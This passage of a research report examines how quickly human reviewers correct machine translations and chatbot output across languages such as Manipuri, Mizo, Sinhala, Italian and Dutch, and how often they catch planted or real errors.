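Polish and Finnish have rich word forms and gained little, which fits the grammar explanation, but Swedish has much simpler word forms and gained nothing. Portuguese and Spanish are closely related and had similar speeds for translation from scratch, yet Portuguese post-editing was little more than half as fast as Spanish, which grammar can hardly explain. The agency's clients, texts and linguists differed from language to language, and its managers chose which jobs to post-edit partly by how good they expected the drafts to be.

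Revision is closer to pure checking, since most of the correcting is already done. Revision speed also varies by language. A Dutch reviser got through more than twice as many words per hour as a Polish one. The Danish figures are even more extreme, but many of the recorded speeds are faster than anyone can read.

The agency's software also deleted any idle stretch longer than two minutes, so it did not count long searches for the right term. In a language with few dictionaries or reference texts, a log of this kind would leave out much of the editing time.

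Editing speed was only moderately correlated (−0.37) with the number of characters edited, yet some agencies set pay by how many characters a translator edits. In a summary for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, Terribile asks them to stop because the practice is unfair to translators and may encourage needless edits. It would be especially unfair in a language where each small correction takes a long time.

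### No low-resource language in either study

All the languages in both studies have plenty of digital text. Sarti and colleagues chose their six because mBART-50 had been trained on fairly similar amounts of data in each. This was sensible for studying grammar, but it removes most of the variation in resources. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (2025) describes a more detailed dataset that Sarti and others collected later, but that dataset covers only Dutch and Italian, the two languages where drafts already helped most.

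DivEMT gives an indirect estimate of how much weaker drafts slow translators down. Their median speed was 15% to 25% lower, depending on the language, when they edited mBART-50's drafts instead of Google's. The slowdown is limited because translators can discard a hopeless draft and start again, which would have taken about 1.3 times as long in Vietnamese and 2.1 times as long in Dutch and Italian. Bad drafts alone are therefore unlikely to make translations into one language take ten times as long to check as those into another. The time needed to check a chatbot's answer has a similar limit only if the reviewer could have written the answer unaided.

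The estimate assumes that reviewers have good dictionaries, keyboards and reference texts, which a low-resource language may lack. Evidence about languages without these resources has to come from experiments such as the one in Manipuri and Mizo. Any such experiment also needs to time translation from scratch, because poor drafts are only one possible reason why reviewers in one language might take twice as long as reviewers in another. The Turkish and Ukrainian translators in DivEMT differed by that much when they worked without a draft.

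## Editing when the AI system and the writing tools are weak

Meetei and colleagues timed people correcting machine translations into Manipuri and Mizo. The drafts in both languages were so poor that the editors changed about three quarters of the text. The Manipuri editors took 16 seconds per word, while the Mizo editors took 3.5, hardly more than other editors needed for Hindi drafts with almost no errors. So a bad draft doesn't by itself make correction slow. The script, keyboard, dictionaries and editor can matter as much, and some of these also affect whether a draft is worth correcting.

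### Manipuri, Mizo and Hindi in 2020

Meetei and colleagues drew 200 sentences at random from the *Imphal Free Press*, an English-language daily in the Indian state of Manipur. No commercial system offered Manipuri or Mizo at the time, so they built their own with an older statistical method, which assembles sentences from phrases found in existing translations. They also tried a neural network on the Manipuri data, but it scored zero because there were so few examples. For the Hindi drafts, they used Google Translate. Two native speakers per language, all students of computing or science, edited the drafts and were told to keep as much of the text as possible.

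None of these editors was a translator, so the team added a control group of seven German students taking a master's in translation, who corrected DeepL's German version of the same sentences.

| English into | Source of draft | Editors | Editing effort (0–100) | Seconds per sentence | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipuri | in-house system | 2 | 76 | 401 | 16.1 |
| Mizo | in-house system | 2 | 75 | 91 | 3.5 |
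| Hindi | Google Translate | 2 | 2 | 72 | 2.9 |
| German | DeepL | 7 | 7 | 49 | not reported |

Editing effort is a score from the editing software that counts changed words, much like an edit rate.

Meetei and colleagues argue that the German results make the Hindi ones credible, and that the gap between Hindi and the two smaller languages is therefore reliable. The gap is probably reliable, but the table can't show that the languages caused it. The Manipuri and Mizo drafts came from home-made systems with very little training data, while Hindi and German had strong commercial systems. A commercial draft in Mizo, had one existed, might have needed few changes too. Nobody translated the sentences from scratch, so there is no way to tell whether the Manipuri drafts saved any time.

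### Why Manipuri took so much longer than Mizo

Meetei and colleagues' main explanation is the script. Mizo uses the Roman alphabet, like English. The Manipuri text was in Bengali script, but in Manipur it is mostly news reporters who use that script, and people write to one another in Roman letters. The Manipuri editors took a typing test to check this explanation. They typed 1,153 words of English in 3,001 seconds (2.6 seconds per word) and 1,148 words of Manipuri in 5,610 seconds (4.9 seconds per word).

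Sharing a script with English also reduces the number of corrections. Both in-house systems left unrecognized words in English. For example, both drafts of a test sentence about a posting to Tamenglong kept "tamenglong" in Roman letters. That is fine in Mizo, but in Manipuri somebody has to respell the name in Bengali script. The editing records fit this explanation. Mizo sentences with more nouns tended to need less editing (a correlation of −0.30), whereas in Manipuri the number of nouns made no difference.

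Word structure probably contributed as well, though it can't explain much of the difference in time. Manipuri attaches the equivalents of "the" and "on" to the end of the noun, so a draft can have the right noun and still get the word wrong. But sentences with many such small words needed more editing in both languages, and the link was slightly stronger in Mizo (0.27 against 0.16). Long Manipuri words might inflate the seconds per word, but that doesn't explain the difference either, because the Manipuri training text has only 8% fewer words than its English counterpart.

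Typing speed doesn't explain most of the gap either. Even if the editors had retyped every word, the Bengali script would have added only 2.3 seconds per word, compared with the 12.6-second gap between Manipuri and Mizo. Copying a text is easier than composing one, and an editor unsure of a spelling may stop to look it up, so the script presumably added more time than the typing test indicates. The rest of the gap may come from differences between individual editors. Sarti and colleagues found that one professional could take more than twice as long as another in the same language, and here there were only two students per language.

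The Mizo students edited surprisingly quickly. At 3.5 seconds per word, they rewrote most of a bad draft about as fast as the Turkish professionals in DivEMT, the fastest of its six groups, translated from scratch. Either the Mizo editors were very fluent or they left many errors uncorrected, which light editing allows. Nobody graded the results, so it is unclear which. The Hindi average is also doubtful, because the times per sentence had a mean of 72 seconds and a standard deviation of 168. A few very long times, perhaps interruptions, must have pulled the average up. A typical Hindi sentence probably took much less than 72 seconds, in which case Mizo was further behind Hindi than the averages suggest.

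### How editing time responds to better drafts

To isolate the effect of the draft, an experiment has to hold the language constant and vary the system. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn did this for English into Spanish in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (2016). They trained nine systems, starting with 14.7 million sentence pairs and halving the data each time, down to 57,000. Nine professional translators each corrected some output from every system.

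The translators took 4.06 seconds per word with the best system and 5.03 with the worst. On average, each extra point on the BLEU overlap score saved 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to 4% of the time. The difference is surprisingly small, given that the worst system had less than half a percent as much translated text as the best. The slowdown would probably be larger for a low-resource language, because all nine systems also had a large stock of ordinary Spanish text, which helps a system write fluently.

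The worst system led to the worst final text as well as the slowest editing. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn checked the corrected sentences for remaining errors and set a pass mark. Even after correction, 24% of the sentences drafted by the worst system fell below it, compared with 11% for the best system. However, the quality of the final text did not fall steadily as the systems got worse, and only one pair of systems differed significantly.

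*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment from English into Czech with neural systems, which had replaced the older statistical ones. Fifteen professionals worked on 99 passages. Some passages came with a draft from one of 13 systems, some with a finished human translation presented like the other drafts, and some with no draft.

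In the Czech results, BLEU scores were not consistently related to editing speed. Across all 13 systems, each additional BLEU point went with very slightly slower editing, by 0.044 seconds per word. Among the eight best systems alone, each point went with editing that was 0.514 seconds per word faster, three times the Spanish figure, but Zouhar and colleagues warn against treating this as a real effect. Output from the lowest-scoring system took 5.1 seconds per word to correct, while output from one of the highest-scoring took 8.0. Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word, and editing was slower than that for six of the systems, though the overall difference between editing and translating from scratch was not significant.

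Part of this is probably noise, because only one person corrected each system's version of a given document, and a slow editor could make a good system look bad. Better drafts did need fewer changes, but editing time did not follow quality. So even within one language, a difference of a few points in automatic scores can be a poor guide to how many hours the editing takes.

### When it is quicker to start again

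At some point a draft becomes so bad that correcting it takes longer than writing the text afresh. The cost formula for an item also works per word:

seconds per word = r + h × c

Here r is the time to read and judge a word of the draft, h is the share of words the editor changes, and c is the time per changed word. If writing from scratch takes w seconds per word, the two methods take equally long when r + h × c = w, so the break-even edit rate is:

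h = (w − r) ÷ c

The Czech experiment gives two of the three numbers. Writing from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word. Going through the finished human translation took 3.2, which is a fair estimate of r, though a little high because the editors changed some of the text. The time needed to change a word is unknown. If it equals the 6.0 seconds it takes to write one from scratch, the break-even edit rate is (6.0 − 3.2) ÷ 6.0, or 47%. If it is 8 seconds, because the editor must also work out what went wrong, the rate falls to 35%.

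A direct measurement came out near the lower figure. Parra Escartín and Arcedillo (2015), in *Living on the edge*, had staff translators at a Spanish agency translate a software manual from English, partly from scratch and partly by editing machine drafts. They compared speeds at different edit rates, using the text of eight translators. Editing a draft was faster than translating from scratch when the edit rate was below 30% and slower when it was above 40%, with mixed results in between. The equivalent BLEU threshold was about 45, but this score compares the draft with each translator's own corrected version, so it tends to be much higher than an ordinary BLEU score. The agency's earlier projects, all from English into Spanish, pointed to similar thresholds. Translation agencies already followed a comparable rule by custom, usually giving no discount for reusing an old translation that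 matches less than 75% of the new text.

Researchers have also measured how accurate an automatic speech transcript must be before correcting it saves time. Accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016) describes two studies in which online workers lost time by starting from an automatic transcript unless its word error rate was below about 30%. Workers can usually limit the time they lose by discarding a bad transcript and typing from scratch, but they might not realise that it is too poor to be useful.

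The 30% figure is also not a fixed rule. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival* (2022) reports on recordings that mix a language under revival with English commentary. Draft transcripts of the English saved time even at a word error rate of 36%, perhaps because the transcribers had already spent nearly 40 hours on the same speaker's English. The total time for a half-hour recording fell from 2.95 to 2.36 hours, though the automatic transcripts covered only the English parts. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) found the opposite for Icelandic, where correcting automatic transcripts took 1.52 seconds per word, compared with 1.32 for the fully manual process.

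*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) says that speech recognition can now reliably achieve error rates below 30%. That is plausible for English in a quiet room, but it is not a safe assumption for a language with only a few hours of recordings.

### A slow keyboard makes drafts more useful

Weak writing tools make correction slower, but they don't all move the break-even edit rate in the same direction. A slow keyboard adds time to every word the editor types, whether in a correction or in a new translation. If typing took the Czech translators an extra 2.3 seconds per word, as it did the Manipuri editors, both w and c would rise from 6.0 to 8.3 seconds, and the break-even edit rate would rise from 47% to about 61%. Worse drafts would then be worth keeping, because each correct word would save more typing time.

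Missing dictionaries can have the opposite effect. An editor who can't easily confirm a term has to investigate it even when the draft is right, so reading slows down too. If this adds 2 seconds to all three numbers, the break-even edit rate falls from 47% to 35%. These percentages are illustrations based on borrowed figures, and nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly.

A study of Hindi gives some support to the point about typing. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma, 2021), professional translators worked on 200 passages of English news, alternating between editing a machine draft and translating from scratch. Without a draft they translated 359 words per hour, or 10 seconds per word, which is slower than any of the six language groups in DivEMT. With a draft they translated 979 words per hour, a gain of 172%, which is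 also larger than in any of those groups. Keystrokes per English character fell from 1.33 to 0.54, and a separate group of raters found no clear difference in quality.

The large gain may be due partly to slow typing and partly to translators' willingness to trust the machine. The drafts were good, and some translators accepted many of them unchanged. Individual results ranged from a loss of 7% to a gain of 411%. The translator who lost time changed every draft, while the two who gained more than 400% left at least a fifth of them unchanged. Ahsan and colleagues excluded a tenth translator, who had accepted 68% of the drafts unchanged.

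### Sinhala drafts on both sides of the threshold

Newer data give an idea of where current drafts fall. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, assembled about 66,000 English sentences with machine translations into Sinhala and the versions that professional editors made of them, plus about 39,000 for Tamil. The edit rates for Sinhala were:

| Text | Translation system | Edit rate |
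|---|---|---|
| News | Google Translate | 8% |
| Wikipedia | Google Translate | 15% |
| Mathematics and health | Google Translate | 24% |
| Literature | Google Translate | 25% |
| Text from the web | NLLB-1.3B | 59% |

If the Spanish threshold of 30% to 40% holds for Sinhala, all of Google's drafts were worth correcting, but most of those from NLLB-1.3B, a small open model, were not. The texts differed, so the model isn't the only cause of the 59%. But the choice of system can evidently determine whether an organisation's Sinhala editors save or lose time, and the choice of text alone can triple the edit rate.

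These rates also overstate the number of errors, because the editors were free to improve the style. Wijesiri and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify a sample of the literary edits, and three native speakers checked part of its work. The model classified 49.5% of the sample as purely stylistic. In news, most of the edits were quick fixes to punctuation and spelling. Two Sinhala texts with the same edit rate could therefore need quite different amounts of thought. The researchers collected the edits to train models that correct translations automatically, but those models made the literary drafts worse.

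### Dictionaries, spelling and editing software

Looking things up can take more time than typing. In the 2016 experiment, the slowest of the nine Spanish translators, at 6.4 seconds per word, had one of the lower edit rates. This person left the editing window more than 100 times per text, probably to search the web. The two fastest translators, at under 3 seconds per word, left it three to five times. All nine could find plenty of Spanish text online, but an editor working in a language with few reference texts may search for just as long and find nothing.

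Specialised vocabulary makes this worse. *Post-editing a chapter of a specialized textbook into 7 languages* (Shah, Boitet and colleagues, 2015) describes students editing translations of an English book on bioelectromagnetism, the study of electricity and magnetism in living tissue. Ahsan and colleagues report that editing in that study took three to five times as long when the target was an Indian language. Shah and colleagues attribute this to terminology, because the Indian languages' technical terms are further from the English ones and editors get less help from the source. The students did not translate anything from scratch, so the difference in editing time doesn't separate slow writing from slow correction. Ahsan and colleagues chose news for their own experiment partly to avoid the terminology problem, and let their translators spell an English term in Hindi letters if they couldn't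 find a translation. Their figure of 3.7 seconds per word for edited Hindi therefore applies to fairly easy text.

The effect of a missing spellchecker is harder to measure. When the spellchecker failed in the Spanish experiment, the translators complained, and Sanchez-Torron and Koehn left spelling out of the quality score because of the failure. Many smaller languages have no spellchecker, so the reviewer has to catch every spelling mistake by eye.

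A spellchecker also depends on people agreeing how to spell. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers but no standard written form, and different communities write it in traditional or simplified Chinese characters. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem affected a joint test of chatbots by government AI safety institutes. The Canadian team needed test questions in Hong Kong Cantonese, so they ran Japanese and English originals through Microsoft's translator and had a native speaker correct the output. This took "massive post-editing efforts" because the translator kept switching to Mandarin and simplified characters.

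Software can convert most simplified characters, but repairing the drift into Mandarin takes more work. The two languages share much of their vocabulary, especially names, but differ in many verbs, the small grammatical words and sentence structure, so the corrections are scattered throughout the sentence. The team reports no editing times, so "massive" is its impression.

The chatbots had the same problem when they answered. One of the two replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese questions and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%. The other replied in Mandarin to 43% and in a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese to 42%. A safety reviewer only has to judge such answers, but anyone publishing them in Cantonese would have to rewrite nearly all of them.

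Good editing software saves time where it exists. *IntelliCAT* (2021) describes a tool that flags doubtful words, suggests alternatives and shows which source word each translated word corresponds to. These features cut the time to correct a draft from 688 to 556 seconds per document. *UDAAN* (2022) reports that an English-to-Hindi editing tool made translation about three times as fast, though the test had only six participants, all of whom already used the tool. Features like these depend on models and dictionaries for each language, so the languages where editing is slowest are likely to get them last.

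*Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022) describes work with speakers of Gondi, a language of central India, who had no stable internet connection. The researchers compressed a translation model to run offline on cheap devices, where it offered a panel of likely words to choose from. *INMT-Lite* (Diddee, 2024) reports a later user study in which such offline suggestions made Gondi translators more productive and lowered their mental effort without making the translations worse.

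### Supplying glossaries and past translations

An organisation that can't build a spellchecker may still have a word list and a folder of old translations. In *TULUN*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) tested how useful these are. Their program first produces an ordinary machine translation. It then searches a glossary for words in the source sentence and looks for similar sentences among past translations. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, uses the results to revise the draft. The user sees the changes in colour, next to the glossary entries and past translations that Gemini received.

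They tried it with a health organisation in Timor-Leste that translates training material into Tetun, and with researchers who translate transcripts in Bislama, a national language of Vanuatu. In one Tetun example, the first draft translated "burn" with a general word for a wound, and the revised draft used the medical term from the glossary. In Bislama, the program found a phrase for "potable" in an earlier translation.

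Merx and colleagues report average gains of 17 to 22 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. Most of that gain comes from using a stronger model. For Tetun, the better of the two ordinary translation systems scored 35.8, Gemini with only ten example translations scored 44.6, and the full program scored 47.9. For Bislama, the corresponding scores were 32.6, 45.4 and 48.1. The full program therefore added about three points to Gemini's score with ten examples. The examples raised Gemini's score by 7.6 points in Bislama, from 37.8, but made almost no difference in Tetun.

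A glossary can also make translations worse. In a test on general text in six other languages, the program improved on a large translation model in five. In Rundi, a language of Burundi, it scored 1.3 points lower than the model because Gemini had swapped in glossary words where they didn't belong. When the team removed the glossary, the program scored slightly higher than the model.

None of this measures how much time the program saves the reviewer. Two users rated it highly for usefulness and productivity, but both had co-written the paper. Better drafts and visible glossary entries should reduce corrections and searching, and the health organisation had previously complained of needing "substantial post-editing".

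### No timings with current models

No published study appears to have timed people correcting the output of a 2025 or 2026 model in a low-resource language. The Sinhala and Tamil collection includes the text before and after editing, but no editing times. The recent timings of professionals correcting a language model's drafts are for Dutch.

The break-even formula gives a rough idea of what to expect from better drafts. The Manipuri typing handicap of 2.3 seconds per word applies only to words that the editor changes. At an edit rate of 75%, as in the 2020 drafts, it adds an average of 1.7 seconds per word, and at 10% it adds 0.2 seconds. If current models write much better Manipuri than the 2020 system did, typing should now add far less time. Reading and looking things up would then make up most of the remaining editing time.

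Testing this would require timing each editor on a few hundred sentences, some with drafts and some without, and including enough editors to average out their differences. Finding enough editors may be the hardest part. After the 2020 experiment, Meetei and colleagues wanted more corrected sentences to retrain their systems. They obtained another 656 in Manipuri but none in Mizo, because they lacked editors.

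## How often reviewers notice the errors

The Mizo editors' speed is hard to interpret because nobody counted the errors they left behind. Most timing studies have the same gap. Researchers have measured detection rates far less often than editing time, and no published study appears to compare detection rates for the same errors in high-resource and low-resource languages. The closest is an experiment in Italian and Dutch, in which professional editors working without help corrected 44% of the serious errors that researchers had planted in their drafts. For a wider range of languages, the available figures show how far annotators agree, which is a poor substitute because two reviewers can agree perfectly and both miss most of the errors.

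### Hits and false alarms

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing where the errors are. Researchers can plant errors in a text, which gives them a reliable answer key, but planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make. They can instead have a panel of experts list the errors in real AI output, but the panel overlooks some. Any error that both the panel and the reviewer miss is left out of the calculation, so the reviewer looks better than they are.

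The researcher then counts hits (errors the reviewer caught) and false alarms (correct passages the reviewer changed anyway):

detection rate = hits ÷ errors present

False alarms matter because a reviewer who rewrites every sentence would have a detection rate of 100%. Suppose two reviewers each correct 12 sentences in a text of 100, and 15 of the 100 contain an error:

| | Corrections | Hits | False alarms | Detection rate | Errors missed |
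|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 80% | 3 |
| Reviewer B | 12 | 6 | 6 | 40% | 9 |

Their edit rates and timesheets could be identical, and only the answer key shows that B leaves three times as many errors in the text.

### Thirteen planted errors in Italian and Dutch

In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators, twelve per language, corrected Italian or Dutch machine translations of the same English texts. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, translated by NLLB-3.3B, an open translation model. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the translations, the same ones in both languages. In one abstract, which found no significant differences in patients' principal diagnoses, they deleted the negation so that the translation reported significant differences.

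Six of the translators, three per language, worked on plain drafts, while the rest saw suspected errors highlighted. Each of the six had 13 planted errors to correct, and together they corrected 34 of the 78, or 44%. That is low for professionals, most of whom had more than two years' experience and regularly did post-editing.

The editors corrected some kinds of error much more often than others. Four corrupted acronyms and one pair of swapped numbers accounted for 30 of the 78 possible corrections, and the editors made only 2 of those. They made 32 of the other 48, or 67%. Acronyms may be a special case because they often change between languages (the WHO is the OMS in Italian), so an editor might notice a strange one and assume it is right.

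Sarti and colleagues pool Dutch and Italian when they report these rates, but their other results allow two rough comparisons. For one set of highlights, three other translators per language had first edited the texts, and the researchers highlighted whatever at least two of them had changed. These highlights cover 11 of the 13 planted errors in Dutch but only 5 in Italian. If the errors were already in the drafts at that stage, as seems likely, the Dutch translators were much better at catching them.

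The second comparison favors the Italian editors instead. Another group of translators marked the remaining errors in a sample of the finished texts. Without highlights, editing had reduced the number of major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. Different people marked each language, and the figures are net of any errors the editors added. With three editors per group, either comparison could reflect who took part, so neither is good evidence that Italian or Dutch reviewers are better at noticing errors.

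### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a study of how ordinary users rely on imperfect translations, includes a test item that pairs the Spanish "Habían varias pantallas chicas" with the English "There were several girls in glasses." The English is odd but grammatical, and nobody could tell from it alone that the Spanish is about several small screens. The error probably arose because "chicas" can mean either "girls" or "small".

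Readers seem to judge a translation largely by how well it reads. In a pilot survey, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) found that clumsy language affected users' trust more than errors of meaning did. However, the survey didn't measure whether users noticed the errors, and its participants weren't reviewers with a duty to check.

The evidence is mixed for professional editors, who compare the draft with the source. Nearly all of them missed the swapped numbers and corrupted acronyms in QE4PE, which read smoothly. But the error counts from the finished texts don't show that editors generally miss errors of meaning. Without highlights, the number of mistranslations fell by 49% in Italian and 27% in Dutch, while errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation fell by 28% and 30%, respectively. The Italian editors may have reduced these language errors less than mistranslations because they let small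 slips pass as unimportant or introduced a few while typing.

Output in low-resource languages could therefore have a higher detection rate than English output if most of its errors are visibly broken passages, or a lower one if most are fluent mistakes. The mix can also change as models improve, so the detection rate can fall even when reviewers are just as good at spotting each kind of error and fewer errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of visibly broken passages and 40% of fluent mistakes. In a text with eight broken passages and two fluent mistakes, they catch 80% of the errors and miss two on average. If a better model produces one broken passage and the same two fluent mistakes, they catch 57% and miss 1.3 on average.

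This example assumes that broken passages don't affect how well reviewers spot fluent mistakes, but they might. A reviewer who has spent ten minutes repairing garbled endings may have little attention left for a missing "not", or may be suspicious enough to check every word. In the English–Spanish experiment with nine translation systems, the worst system's drafts led to the worst final text, which fits the first possibility. However, that experiment didn't separate broken passages from fluent mistakes.

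### Highlighting suspected errors

If reviewers miss errors because nothing draws attention to them, software could highlight the doubtful words. QE4PE tested three sets of highlights. The first was based on the changes that the three earlier translators had made, and served as a best case. The second came from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked. The third was based on the translation model's own uncertainty, which the researchers estimated by running the model ten times with random parts switched off and checking how much each word's probability varied.

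| Highlights shown | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Other translators' changes | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained error detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

All three sets raised the correction rate for planted errors by 16 to 19 percentage points, a useful gain, but the editors still missed about 40% of the errors. They missed that many with the uncertainty highlights even though every planted error was highlighted. The deleted negation was highlighted in both languages, but only two of the six editors restored it, compared with three of the six who had no highlights. A difference of one editor is not statistically meaningful, but highlighting a word evidently doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will work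 out what is wrong with it.

Highlights may also draw attention away from text they don't mark. The trained detector missed three of the planted errors in both languages. One was an addition to the text, which all six editors without highlights corrected, compared with three of the six using the detector's highlights. Editors with highlights did slightly better than those without on the other two, which were corrupted acronyms. Again, the numbers are tiny. A bigger concern is that highlights did not consistently improve the finished texts. Italian editors with the uncertainty highlights left 42 major errors, more than twice as many as those with no highlights.

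The two groups of editors also responded differently to highlights. Italian editors changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while Dutch editors changed 14% without them and 9% to 11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. The habits of a few individuals could explain the difference just as well, although the researchers balanced the groups for speed.

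No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster. Most of the editors thought the highlights had not influenced them or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". The results for the planted errors suggest that many editors were wrong. An organisation that asked its reviewers whether highlights helped would probably have stopped using them.

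### Agreement is not detection

Figures that cover many languages almost always measure agreement between reviewers, because researchers can calculate it without an answer key. Raw agreement can be high by chance. For example, two reviewers who each pass 90% of sentences at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1.

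Two related collections of hallucinations, meaning statements that a model has made up, report agreement between annotators (kappa) by language. In both, two native speakers per language compared an original text with a version containing an inserted hallucination. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) reports 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi, while *HalluVerse25* (2025) reports 0.81 for Turkish, 0.75 for English and 0.72 for Arabic. The order differs between the two, probably because it depends on who the two annotators were. Both tasks are much easier than reviewing, since the annotators saw the two versions side by side.

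Two reviewers can agree perfectly and still miss most errors. If a text has ten errors and both reviewers find the same two, kappa is 1 and the detection rate is 20%. Imperfect agreement can also mislead. The share of one reviewer's finds that the other also found is a fair estimate of the detection rate if the reviewers work independently and every error is equally easy to find. When some errors are harder, the estimate is too high because both reviewers tend to miss those errors. For example, suppose two editors, like those in QE4PE, each find two thirds of eight easier errors and one in fifteen of five harder ones. Each finds 5.7 of the 13 on average, or 44%, but they have 3.6 finds in common, which would suggest a detection rate of 63%.

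The WMT translation contest employs annotators in many languages, but its 2025 results don't include detection rates. Kocmi and colleagues left out the quality-control checks of earlier years, citing their cost and low reliability. Instead, everyone working on a language completed the same set of passages, and the organisers correlated their scores. The table gives the results for translation from English. The errors column gives the average number marked per passage, and the last column gives the average score, out of 100, of the best translation system in each language.

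| English into | Annotators | Agreement | Seconds per source word | Minor errors | Major errors | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 90.5 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 91.4 |
| Russian | 6 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 84.8 |
| Italian | 7 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 82.1 |
| Estonian | 8 | 0.53 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 84.9 |
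| Serbian | 4 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 94.4 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 90.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 94.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 82.0 |

Agreement doesn't rise or fall with a language's resources. Bhojpuri, one of the two lowest-resource languages in the contest, has almost the highest agreement, and Chinese, with 39 experienced annotators, has almost the lowest. Kocmi and colleagues also found that neither annotation speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement.

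Low agreement between annotators may have opposite causes in Maasai and Chinese. Scores need some spread to correlate. If nearly all the Chinese translations are good, the remaining differences in score are mostly a matter of taste. If nearly all the Maasai translations are terrible, annotators could all recognise this and still show little correlation, because one might give a passage 5 points and another 12.

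The Maasai error counts are misleading. Annotators marked 1.4 errors per passage in Maasai and 4.9 in Icelandic, although the best Maasai system scored 11.5 and the best Icelandic one 87.5. Presumably the Maasai annotators often marked a whole passage as one major error. At 0.3 seconds per word, the Ukrainian annotators would have had to read the English and the translation at 200 words per minute, with no time left to mark errors. The two annotators still agreed fairly well.

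### When a language has no settled standard

Egyptian Arabic has the highest agreement in the table, but by another count, 60% of its translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. The annotators marked an average of 0.4 major errors per passage, so they found one in at most about 40% of passages. If both figures cover the same translations, the annotators marked no major error in many passages that were in the wrong variety. Three annotators who all consider Modern Standard Arabic acceptable would agree almost perfectly, but for an organisation that wanted Egyptian subtitles, they would all have missed the same error.

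Reviewers who know their language equally well may disagree because they learned different spellings or come from different regions, so their agreement can be low even if neither overlooked anything. Detection rates have the same problem, because whoever writes the answer key must decide which spellings count as wrong. Reviewers from one town could score 90% and those from the next town 60% on the same text.

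Even in a language with a well-established standard, reviewers can disagree about what counts as an error. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a contest in detecting hallucinations in chatbot answers in 14 languages. Annotators highlighted the words they considered false and could consult Wikipedia. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) reports that in an earlier, related contest, the five annotators per item often failed to reach a consensus on whether something was a hallucination.

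Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, tried another method on 150 of Mu-SHROOM's Chinese answers, where the original highlights were inconsistent. In one answer, the highlight covered only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer". The researchers had 40 people rewrite the answers until they were true, with help from Google or GPT-4o, and counted each deleted word or character as a detected hallucination. One answer spelled a film director's name in slightly different characters from the question, which some participants treated as a mistake and others left alone. Foreign names can have several spellings in Chinese, even though it has a standard written form.

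Rewriting appeared to find more errors than highlighting. Counting only tokens (roughly characters) that at least half of the participants had deleted, rewriting identified 269 per answer, compared with 195 for highlighting, and agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.76. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps people more focused. That is plausible, but the study had no answer key, and some of the extra tokens may not have been errors. For example, when a chatbot named the wrong film as a director's debut, one participant also deleted the next sentence, about a prize that film had won. The rewriters also had better search tools than the original annotators.

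Participants in the study took about four minutes per answer, whichever tool they used. Those without a computing background, mostly humanities students, deleted about 25% more than the computer scientists. Many of the questions were about history or art, so knowledge of the subject may have mattered more than familiarity with AI. Similarly, the language-processing experts caught more errors in the French abstracts than the translators did.

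### Whether people check at all

All these studies asked people to look for errors. An ordinary user first has to decide whether to check an answer, and its wording influences that decision. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. The study had 45 bilingual participants for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language, with only the opening of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

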